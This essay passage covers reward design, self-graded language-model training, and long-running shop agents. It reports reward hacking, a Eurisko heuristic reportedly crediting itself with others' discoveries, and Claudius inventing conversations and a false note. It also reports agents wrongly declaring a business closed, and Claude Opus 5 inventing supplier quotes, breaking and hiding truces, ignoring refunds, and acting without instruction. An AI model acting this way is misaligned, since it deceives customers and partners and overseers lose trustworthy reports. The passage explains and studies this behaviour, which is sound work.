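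Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) use a simpler calculation in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*. They adjust the intrinsic reward so that it changes the policy in nearly the same direction as the task reward would.

The reward network of Zheng and colleagues receives the agent's entire history, including its task rewards from earlier episodes. It can therefore reward the same action differently at different times of life. They tested it in four small grid worlds:

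- **A hidden goal.** The goal stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward returning there. Two hand-designed curiosity rewards kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found it.
- **Three objects.** In each lifetime, object A has a fixed value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The network encouraged the agent to try A and C, then to keep choosing the better one. It discouraged B from the start.
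- **A key and three boxes.** The agent has to collect a key before it can open a box. The network learned to reward this, though the key itself is worth nothing. Agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to open a box.
- **Changing values.** A and C swap values every 250 episodes in a lifetime of 1,000. A few episodes before a swap, the network began to penalise the agent's current favourite. This made the policy less fixed, so the agent adapted faster.

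The researchers also trained the reward network to maximise the return from each episode instead of the whole lifetime. This worked less well in every world except the one with the hidden goal. With the three objects, for example, A is worth 0 on average and C is worth 0.25 before the agent has tried anything, so an agent that cares only about the present episode should choose C. But an agent that tries both and then keeps the better one can expect about 0.40 per episode. Trying A loses 0.25 on average and gains about 0.15 in each later episode, so the agent is ahead after two of them, but an episodic objective leaves out those later gains.

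The learned reward also worked for new agents that had reversed controls, could move diagonally, or learned by Q-learning. Policies transferred to agents with reversed controls did badly. But when the controls stayed the same, one policy-transfer method beat the learned reward because its agents didn't have to start from random behaviour.

People set the outer criterion in these experiments by choosing what the objects were worth. If the criterion for greenhouse agents were profit but left out the cost of water, the search would favour a reward that taught them to waste water. Because the network also takes task rewards as input, someone has to keep measuring those rewards while the agent learns.

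The changing-values world also suggests how a learned reward might fail in a longer life. Training on lifetimes of 1,000 episodes doesn't teach the network what to reward after that. Similarly, a greenhouse agent's reward could be learned from ten-year simulations in which the crop changes every third spring. If the grower then settled on tomatoes for good, the reward might keep disrupting a good policy every three years.

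### Language models that write reward code

Language models can write candidate rewards as code. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes the best-known early system, Eureka, from 2023. Eureka gives a language model a task description and the simulated environment's source code. The model writes a reward function, and a reinforcement learner trains with it. The language model then uses a summary of the training statistics to revise the code, in an evolutionary search over many candidates. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. People still specified the tasks and how to measure success.

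Another early system, Text2Reward, matched or beat expert-written rewards on most of 17 tasks. It revises its reward code in response to human feedback, so the outer criterion is partly a person's opinion of the behaviour. A person who watches a short demonstration may approve a greenhouse policy whose damage appears only months later.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that these systems often need human feedback or an extensive search because they treat a complex task as a single whole. It proposes dividing the task into short subtasks that are easier to reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) instead broadens the search to include what the agent should observe as well as what it should be rewarded for. This could matter in the hungry-thirsty world, where an agent that couldn't sense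 thirst would have trouble learning when to drink.

Recent systems also differ in where the outer criterion comes from. *EvoNav* (2026) searches for rewards for robot navigation. Its designers supply a simple starting reward and several performance measures, and a language model edits the reward code to improve weak scores. If no measure covered how close the robot came to people, nothing in the scores would lead the search to add a penalty for frightening them.

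In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), a language model writes functions that assign rewards to an imitating agent, and the search favours those that bring the agent's behaviour closer to an expert's demonstrations. Nobody has to state the expert's goal, but the agent also scores better for copying the expert's faults, such as wasting water.

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) also trains the model that proposes the rewards. It divides the training tasks into two sets. An agent learns from a proposed reward on one set, and the proposer learns from how well that agent performs on the other. This discourages rewards that work only on the tasks the agent has practised. But both sets come from the same collection, so a problem missing from the collection won't affect either score.

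People can read rewards written as code, so a grower might notice that nothing in the program penalises rot. Reading the code is less helpful for judging a line that looks wrong. Sorg's search, for example, produced a penalty for fish that was correct for lifetimes of 20,000 steps and harmful for longer ones. The grower would need to know how long the simulated lifetimes were and what the search counted as success before deciding whether to delete such a line.

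## Language models trained on their own grades

A search for rewards needs a way to score the candidates. A program can also produce its own scores, and Eurisko, an early program that did so, shows the danger. Douglas Lenat built it at Stanford to discover new concepts and new heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to look for them. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), each concept and heuristic had a number called its Worth and a label naming its creator. George Johnson reports that when Eurisko designed fleets for a war game, it cut the Worth of energy guns from 500 to 100, out of a maximum of 1,000, because ships could easily carry enough armour against them. At first every creator label named Lenat, but over time more and more named the heuristic that had produced the concept.

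According to a much-repeated story, one heuristic in Eurisko raised its Worth score by adding its name to valuable discoveries that other heuristics had made. If the story is accurate, this was reward tampering, because the heuristic found nothing and changed the records that determined its score. Lenat also tried letting Eurisko modify its own control code, and reports that this always led to bugs.

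In self-graded training, a language model helps score its own answers. The model answers a question several times, and a program turns the model's own judgements or confidence into a reward for each answer, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. Training then makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

### Where the grades come from

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trained a model on the scores it gave its own answers. Suppose someone asks why tomato leaves curl. The model writes four answers and, following a marking instruction, scores them 4, 2, 3 and 5 out of five. Training then makes the answer that scored 5 more likely and the one that scored 2 less likely. This method suits questions that have no single final answer to check against. The designers still write the marking instruction, but nothing outside the model checks whether the top-scoring answer is true. If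 the model overrated long answers, training would make its answers longer.

*TTRL* (2025) sets rewards by a majority vote among the model's own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues asked their model how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5. The answer is 8, because the squares of 5, 10 and so on up to 40 qualify, while 45² is 2,025. Suppose the model answers 8 five times and 9 three times. Each 8 earns a reward of 1 and each 9 earns 0. If 9 were the majority answer, the correct answer would earn 0. The model doesn't control the questions or the program that counts the votes, but the program has no information about which answer is correct.

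*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses the model's confidence as the reward. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the reward is high when these probabilities are far from equal. It is calculated by averaging ln(1/(Vp)) over all V possible next tokens, where p is each token's probability, and then averaging the results over all positions in the answer.

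In a simplified version of the squares question, only four tokens can come next. After one line of reasoning, the model gives the correct answer, 8, a probability of 0.7 and each alternative 0.1, which contributes 0.43. After another, it gives 9 a probability of 0.97 and each alternative 0.01, which contributes 2.08. The reasoning that leads to the wrong answer earns nearly five times as much for that token. The designers choose the questions and the formula, but the formula doesn't use the correct answer.

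In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes programming problems and solves them. For example, it might write a program that reverses a list and then drops the first item, choose 3, 1, 4 as the input, and predict the output. A computer runs the program and gets 1, 3, so the model earns 1 for predicting 1, 3 and 0 for anything else. Although the model chooses the problem, it can't choose the result of running the code. Running the code also doesn't show whether the problem was worth solving, so the designers need another rule about which problems are suitable. R-Zero, another 2025 system, rewards a problem-setting model most when the solving model is about 50 per cent confident. But it grades the solutions by majority vote, so both the problems and the grades come from models.

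### What happened to a model that trained on its own votes

Early gains were large. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an open mathematics model from Alibaba.

Shafayat and colleagues started from the same model and trained it for longer. At each step, the model answered 16 questions 32 times each, and every answer that matched the most common one for its question earned a reward of 1. They used three collections of problems in separate runs: 12,000 from the MATH dataset, 919 from past papers of AIME, an American school competition, and 17,398 from a harder collection called DAPO. They tested the model on three other sets of competition problems and compared it with a model trained with the correct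 answers.

With MATH and AIME, training with the vote reached about the same peak accuracy as training with correct answers. With all three collections, peak accuracy was about double that of the untrained model. On DAPO, accuracy peaked at roughly 75 per cent of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached. This peak came after about 400 to 600 steps of 16 questions each, or about half of one pass through the collection. Accuracy then collapsed, while the model trained with correct answers kept improving slowly. Training on MATH also ended in collapse when it went beyond two passes.

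During the collapse, the reward from the vote jumped. By step 1,200, the model was giving 1 as its final answer to every question, along with some unrelated text. Its whole response to the squares question was the word "espionage", a dash, and a 1 in the box for final answers.

The vote compares the model's answers only with each other. If 60 per cent of the answers to each question match the most common one, the average reward is 0.6. If the model answers "1" to every question, all its answers match and the reward is 1, the highest possible. The program that counted the votes worked correctly, so this is reward hacking and not tampering.

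The model could also earn the full reward by giving one consistent answer per question, and those answers could all be right. But it would have to solve each question, or at least settle on an answer to it, whereas answering 1 also works for questions it has never seen. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that this is why large, difficult sets of questions cause collapse. When they trained the model on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024, it came to answer nearly every question consistently, and its accuracy stayed high.

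The model also stopped learning. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same question, so once all 32 answers agree and earn 1, it has nothing to adjust. An agent meant to run for years soon stops learning from its reward with a small, fixed set of questions, but if it gets a steady supply of new ones, training favours giving the same answer to all of them.

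### Replications and longer runs

He and colleagues tested five self-generated rewards on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and tuned the settings for each. Performance eventually fell under nearly all settings. When they combined the settings that had best stabilised training, it still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favours short answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, and a hundred have 0.00003. The model's answers became too short. Two rewards based on average uncertainty led to repetition, because a phrase is easy to predict after the model has written it several times. The majority vote and the confidence reward from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* declined most slowly.

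To see whether self-grading corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using one of the uncertainty rewards. By the end, the model's answer had changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it was most likely to give at the start.

They also proved that if the majority vote always picks the same answer, the probability of that answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. In an idealised version of the training, each round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by the same factor. If that factor is 2, an answer that starts with a probability of 40 per cent reaches 57 per cent after one round, 91 per cent after four and more than 99 per cent after ten. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition about the model's most probable answer.

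In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. When He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems using three random seeds, all the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes an explanation using a mathematical model in which the preferred answer to each problem depends on a quantity specific to that problem and a bias shared by all problems, such as a tendency to answer 1. With N problems, the shared bias receives all of the training, while each problem's own quantity receives only 1/N of it. The bias grows as long as the model is undecided about most problems and shrinks once it is confident. With two possible answers and three votes per problem, the model is undecided when each answer has a probability between about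 21 and 79 per cent.

Suppose the bias doubles every 100 steps, and the model needs 300 steps to become confident about its problems. The bias grows eightfold, which may be harmless. With three times as many problems, the model needs 900 steps and the bias grows 512-fold. Ding derives an approximate formula for the number of problems at which collapse begins:

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the small random bias at the start, λ is how strongly the problems share it, and G falls as the model's initial confidence rises. Halving the coupling λ therefore allows roughly four times as many problems. In simulations with λ at 0.1 and a fairly uncertain model, the threshold was about 536 problems.

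Ding then trained a small neural network to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version in which the problems could not share a bias never collapsed. Adding a shared bias back caused collapses, and almost every run collapsed when the bias was strong enough. This supports the claim that shared bias causes collapse, but the theory was less good at predicting outcomes. Forecasts based on measurements of the untrained network were correct in 71 per cent of cases, and they mostly erred by predicting too few collapses.

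### How wrong votes can still help

Sharpening alone doesn't explain the early gains, because training on wrong answers can improve performance on other problems. In one study, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong, and its accuracy on two competition tests still rose.

Wilson and colleagues explain this at the level of whole batches. Each training step combines the adjustments from many problems into one update, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's response to it. Useful adjustments, such as those that favour sound reasoning, tend to point the same way and add up, while errors from individual wrong votes point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. Suppose each problem contributes 1 unit of useful change and 5 units of error in a random direction. With 25 problems, the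 useful change and the error both come to about 25 units. With 2,500 problems, the useful change is 2,500 units and the error is about 250.

To test the idea, the researchers took correct grades and reversed some of them, either at random or by a fixed rule that picked the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers. They then estimated how closely the direction of the resulting update matched that of an update from correct grades. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative value means the update points away from the one produced by correct grades. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

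| Share of grades reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Whether the errors share a pattern therefore matters more than how many there are. The majority vote scored 0.997 on this measure and the confidence reward scored 0.902, which rose to 0.969 after correcting for answer length.

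These measurements cover only the first 20 steps of training, far too few to reach the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Always answering 1 is an error with a shared pattern, so it would not cancel out. Even in these 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues found a hint of trouble, because errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

After 20 steps, training on the vote had raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for training on correct grades. But it had raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts by only 2.6 points, from 74.7 to about 77.2 per cent, compared with 9.9 points for correct grades. So the model mostly learned from the vote to give on its first attempt an answer that it could already have reached by voting. It did learn something more on the hardest problems, where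 13 of 66 that had a wrong majority at the start had a right one at the end, about three times as many as repeated sampling would produce by chance.

### How much a random reward can do

Some of the gain from self-grading may not come from the grades. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the effects of reward errors. TTRL improved the same model by 18.8 points on the same test, so that figure alone can't show that the model learned from its votes.

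The effect depended heavily on the model. With random rewards, the Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations:

- The training algorithm limits how far one update can change an answer's probability. This limit can strengthen habits the model already has, including a habit of reasoning in computer code that suits these problems.
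- The model may have met the test during its earlier training. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B.
- Strong models may benefit from random rewards in general. On this view, the effect of the limit is too small to explain the gains, which also appear in some models outside the Qwen family.

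*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math is highly sensitive to how a question is formatted, and that leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can substantially change its baseline accuracy. A model that only learned to use the box could therefore seem to have improved at mathematics.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separates the effects of the prompt and the reward. An OLMo-2 model was trained with rewards decided by a coin toss. Its prompts were strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a maths problem. After 500 steps, its accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions. The paper argues that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

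Voting probably achieves more than random rewards do. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on MATH, training on the vote worked as well as training on correct answers on each of their test sets, including AIME 2025. Wilson and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that the update from the vote agreed almost perfectly with the update from correct grades, while the update from a random reward showed almost no agreement with it. But these results come mainly from Qwen models. To show how much a model learned from its own grades, a study needs to compare them with random rewards, include models from several families and use a test written after the models' training data was collected.

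### Remedies and outside checks

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse. The first was to hold back 1 per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems, with correct answers, and stop training when accuracy on them peaked. The second was to collect the votes once, from the untrained model, so that the target answers couldn't change. Accuracy reached a similar peak without the instability, though Wilson and colleagues later found that fixed votes pushed the model towards correct answers much more weakly than fresh ones. The third was to train on the easiest third of the problems, identified without correct answers by picking those with the largest majorities. The model trained on this subset three times over without collapsing, but the average reward soon levelled off at about 0.9, which left little to learn from.

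*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tries to catch wrong votes before training reinforces them. It again found a rise followed by a rapid decline, and the votes became less accurate before the decline began. Removing the wrong votes stabilised training, which suggests that they caused the collapse. Because this method requires knowing which votes are wrong, the paper proposes obtaining correct answers to some of the problems.

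*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the stage at which correct answers disappear from the vote. A model that gives the correct answer 2 per cent of the time has about a 48 per cent chance of getting at least one of 32 attempts right. If it gives the correct answer 0.1 per cent of the time, that chance falls to 3 per cent. A majority vote doesn't reward a single correct attempt, although a grader with the correct answer would.

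TTRL-Guard monitors for this disappearance and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes fixed. Another method, Co-Rewarding, checks whether the model gives the same answer to a reworded question, and adds a slowly changing copy of the model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey that describes both, points out that agreement among a model's answers still gives no independent guarantee that they are correct.

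To stop the small network from giving the same answer every time, Ding gave it a bonus for using both possible answers equally often across all the problems. The network then used both answers, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it divided the problems by a pattern unrelated to their sums.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, which may make self-grading more reliable. He et al. used a puzzle called Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 3, 5 and 9, for instance, it could write 3 × 5 + 9. The same model then judged whether the expression was correct. Around step 200 of training, these judgements became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but they recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions improved from over 60 per cent accuracy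 to over 80 per cent. The version without that training succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction.

He et al. classify this as an external reward, although the model itself gives the verdict. It is external only in that arithmetic has a definite answer, which the model can usually work out. Running a program or checking a formal proof is more independent of the model, because training the model doesn't change how the checker works.

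Current evidence suggests that a model that has to keep improving on new problems needs an outside check of this stronger kind. A person doesn't have to be involved at every step, and a few hundred correct answers may be enough to decide when to stop training. But stopping doesn't help an agent that is supposed to keep learning for years. The check also has to be reliable. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't exploit a flaw in a check if the model is too weak to produce the answer that triggers it, so a flaw that was harmless at first could become exploitable as the model improves.

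### The designers' formula and the model's verdicts

Designers chose to grade the model's output by counting votes, measuring confidence or running code. Rewards based on votes and confidence are intrinsic, like the greenhouse agent's reward for forecasting errors. The model supplies the votes and confidence scores, but it doesn't decide that agreement or confidence should count as success.

The model-as-judge method comes closest to a reward the model makes for itself. Given an instruction such as "Mark each answer out of five", the model grades mostly by what it learned earlier about good answers. If training changes the judge along with the answers, its standard can drift even though nobody has edited the instruction. The answers rewarded by majority vote can drift too. The voting rule stayed the same throughout the DAPO run, but by step 1,200 an answer of 1 to the squares question earned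 the full reward.

Running code removes this drift from the grading, because a program's output doesn't depend on the model's changing preferences. In a system like Absolute Zero, the drift could still affect the choice of problems. If the designers' rule was based only on difficulty, a model could spend years correctly solving list puzzles of the right difficulty without learning anything a grower could use.

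## Observations of language-model agents left running

Most language-model agents that people leave running don't train on their own grades or anyone else's while they work. Their parameters stay fixed, and they usually receive no reward. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* that such a model can't adapt to new tasks unless someone retrains it. The agent's behaviour on its hundredth day therefore comes from habits it acquired in training and the text it receives that day.

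### An instruction, some notes and a loop

A language model writes a reply and then does nothing until a program calls it again. To turn the model into an agent, a programmer writes a loop that sends it an instruction and a record of recent events. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or the controls of a greenhouse vent. The loop carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This could go on for years even if the model has no reason to continue, because the loop makes the next call regardless of what the model wrote last.

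The agent's record soon becomes too long for the model to read at once. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents that run a simulated vending machine, and in most experiments the loop passed only the latest 30,000 tokens to the model. The agents could keep notes in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries, and a database searchable by meaning. Once a lesson has dropped out of the text passed to the model, it affects the agent only if the agent wrote it down and looks it up. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never retrieved them.

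If an agent replied without using a tool, the loop sent it a reminder to continue its mission. This reminder is a prompt, not a reward. Zheng, Shi and colleagues define a reward function that can return written feedback such as "Good job!" as well as a number, but if the model's parameters are fixed, such praise affects the agent only while the text remains in the record or the notes.

### How training episodes end

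In training, these models mostly work on tasks that end. For example, a model might repair a faulty program, after which a grader runs tests and gives a reward. How the episode ends can affect what the model learns about stopping. The following analysis is based on how reinforcement learning works in general, not on any company's account of how it trained these models.

Suppose the training program stops every episode after 50 steps and grades the result. A model that repairs a fault in 30 steps earns the same reward whether it spends the other 20 checking its work or doing nothing, as long as it doesn't spoil the repair. The model never has to recognise that the repair is finished, and it could learn to fill time harmlessly.

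In a continuing task, the learning algorithm also needs a value for the situation at the cut-off. If the greenhouse agent earns 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, a healthy greenhouse is worth about 100 at step 50. An algorithm that records 0 at the cut-off treats the interruption as a permanent closure. It can avoid this error by using its own estimate of later rewards.

The model may instead decide when to stop, by giving a final answer or using a tool that ends the episode. Suppose a correct repair earns a reward of 1, the present repair has a 60 per cent chance of being correct, and another round of checks would raise this to 70 per cent. The model should run the checks if they reduce the reward by 0.05, but stop if they reduce it by 0.15. Every successful episode ends with the model declaring its work finished, so training reinforces the declaration as well as the work. If the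 reward includes a penalty for time, training also favours giving up early on tasks that look hopeless. Both habits are useful for repairs, but the work of running a greenhouse is never finished.

An episode can also end because the model has reached its time or token limit. If unfinished work earns nothing, the model has a reason to submit something before then. Until the limit is reached, another attempt is often worthwhile. If each attempt to get past an obstacle has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 64 per cent. But some obstacles are restrictions that the operator imposed deliberately. Unless the grader penalises it, getting around a restriction earns the same reward as solving the problem properly.

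### A simulated shop

Vending-Bench comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Backlund and Petersson gave each agent $500 and charged it a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices, stock the vending machine and collect the cash. A formula determined sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety of goods. A run lasted for 2,000 messages, or ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs, and a typical run used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours.

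The score was net worth, counted as cash plus unsold stock at its purchase price. One person with no knowledge of the task also played once, for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Share of run until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% |
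| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50% |

On average, the best models made more money than the person, but in its average run every model stopped selling before the end. Net worth also overstated how well some of them did. In the run where its net worth was highest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new goods when it could have restocked from its own storage, and the unsold goods counted towards its score. Of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more cash than the initial $500.

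A full memory doesn't explain why sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. In tests of GPT-4o mini with different memory limits, agents that could see more of their history did worse.

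### Stopping and looping

Many of the failures began with a small mistake about time. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods had arrived by the morning of that date, although they could arrive later in the day. When it tried to stock the machine, it got an error. The agent could have recovered by waiting a few hours, but it often started working on some other supposed problem.

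In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model also misread the rules. It wrote as if ten days without sales meant failure, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the $2 daily fee. It announced that the business had closed, and when the fee continued to be charged, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. The loop kept prompting it to continue, and it kept replying that there was no business left to run. It still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

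In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini made a similar mistake about a delivery, then began describing its actions in words instead of using the tool-call format. This went on for about 1,300 messages, in which it repeatedly wrote that it was moving on to the next day, but the day never changed.

Some agents recovered. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it was writing a story about an agent that reluctantly checks its inbox. While writing it, the model reread a delivery email, noticed the date and worked out that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them. It then had the machine stocked and made some sales.

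These agents stopped for different reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's messages wrongly describe the business as no longer existing, which is consistent with its refusal to continue. The refusal may also reflect a trained habit of declaring a task over, but Backlund and Petersson tested finished models and couldn't examine how training had produced the behaviour. The o3-mini run is harder to explain that way, because the model repeatedly wrote that it would carry on.

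In a variation that comes close to testing what keeps an agent active, the researchers removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. This made the business easier to run, but sales didn't rise. Without the fee, the agent seemed to get stuck waiting day after day. The fee never changed the model's parameters, but a shrinking balance may have prompted the model to act. Five runs of one small model, with large differences between them, aren't enough to establish this. The result is still a reason to tell the greenhouse agent about costs and problems as they arise, rather than rely on an instruction it received months ago.

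### Losing the goal in a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar test with real goods and customers. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It was told that it owned the shop, that it should generate profits and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, write notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs did the physical work.

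The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It gave away goods and handed out discount codes to people who asked for them. The steepest loss followed a large purchase of metal cubes, which it then sold for less than it paid.

The discounts are the clearest example of an agent moving away from its instructions. Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, and one of them pointed out that employees made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

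Anthropic suggests that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. If so, each new customer triggered a habit that conflicted with the instruction to make a profit. Poor memory could produce the same behaviour, if the decision to end discounts had dropped out of the record and Claudius didn't look it up. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties, and the episode is consistent with either explanation.

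Notes can also preserve mistakes. At the end of March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent employee of Andon Labs, then claimed to be a person who would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, it wrote a note about a meeting that never happened, in which Anthropic's security team had supposedly told it that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop. The false note happened to help in this case, but an agent that ran for years could just as easily act on a false note about a supplier or a price.

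In the project's second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better tools, including one for setting itself reminders. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, with a tool for setting business targets. According to The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, although the agents were still open to manipulation. The business expanded to three cities, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Seymour Cash and its targets may have helped Claudius keep to its goal, but Anthropic changed the tools and other parts of the set-up at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

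The improvement also depended on the customers. Futurism reports that a newsroom shop run by the same kind of agent ended in financial ruin in December 2025. The wider trial was small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven real machines, which had together taken in just over $14,000.

### Measuring goal drift

Project Vend had no comparison group, and its customers chose how much to pressure the agent. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test of goal drift, in which an agent's behaviour moves away from its original goal over time. The researchers stated a goal in the agent's instructions, then exposed the agent to competing objectives as it worked.

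All the models drifted from their goal to some extent. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. As the record grew longer, the models became more likely to continue patterns in the text, and this tendency was associated with drift. This suggests how a small lapse could spread. If a greenhouse agent's record shows that it skipped the mould check on forty mornings, that pattern may lead it to skip the check on the forty-first, even though it still has the instruction to check.

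A hundred thousand tokens is small for a working agent; a typical Vending-Bench run used about 250 times as many. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a related weakness in a newer OpenAI model built for long tasks, which was worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work. Training the model to remember instructions helped it follow them for longer. OpenAI gives no figures for either finding, so it's unclear how quickly memory failed or how long the improvement lasted.

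### Pursuing the goal too literally

The latest version of the simulated shop lasts a full year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so unsold stock no longer counts. In his May 2026 talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson gave its length as 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on his slide.

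Scores have risen quickly. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned its starting balance of $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500. In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182, still only about 18 per cent of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn. These balances suggest that the leading models now keep their shops going much longer than the models of early 2025 did. Concern has shifted to how they make their money.

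Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, called Arena, in which several models operate machines at the same location and each is tasked with making more money than the others. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 invented rival quotes in negotiations with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 broke one agreement with Kimi K3 and hid the breach from it for a week. Claude Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being instructed to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

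Refunds show how a narrow goal can lead to this behaviour. Over six runs, Claude Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54. In one run, it wrote in its reasoning that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. An owner who tells a human manager to make money usually doesn't have to add that the manager should pay the refunds the business owes. The models could report misconduct to a management address, but every message got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

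Misconduct wasn't necessary for winning, since GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still came first. The $11,182 balance seems to come from the single-agent test, as TechFeed reports. TechRepublic attributes it to the competitive runs, apparently by mistake. TechFeed gives Arena scores of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, which fits the report that Sol won.

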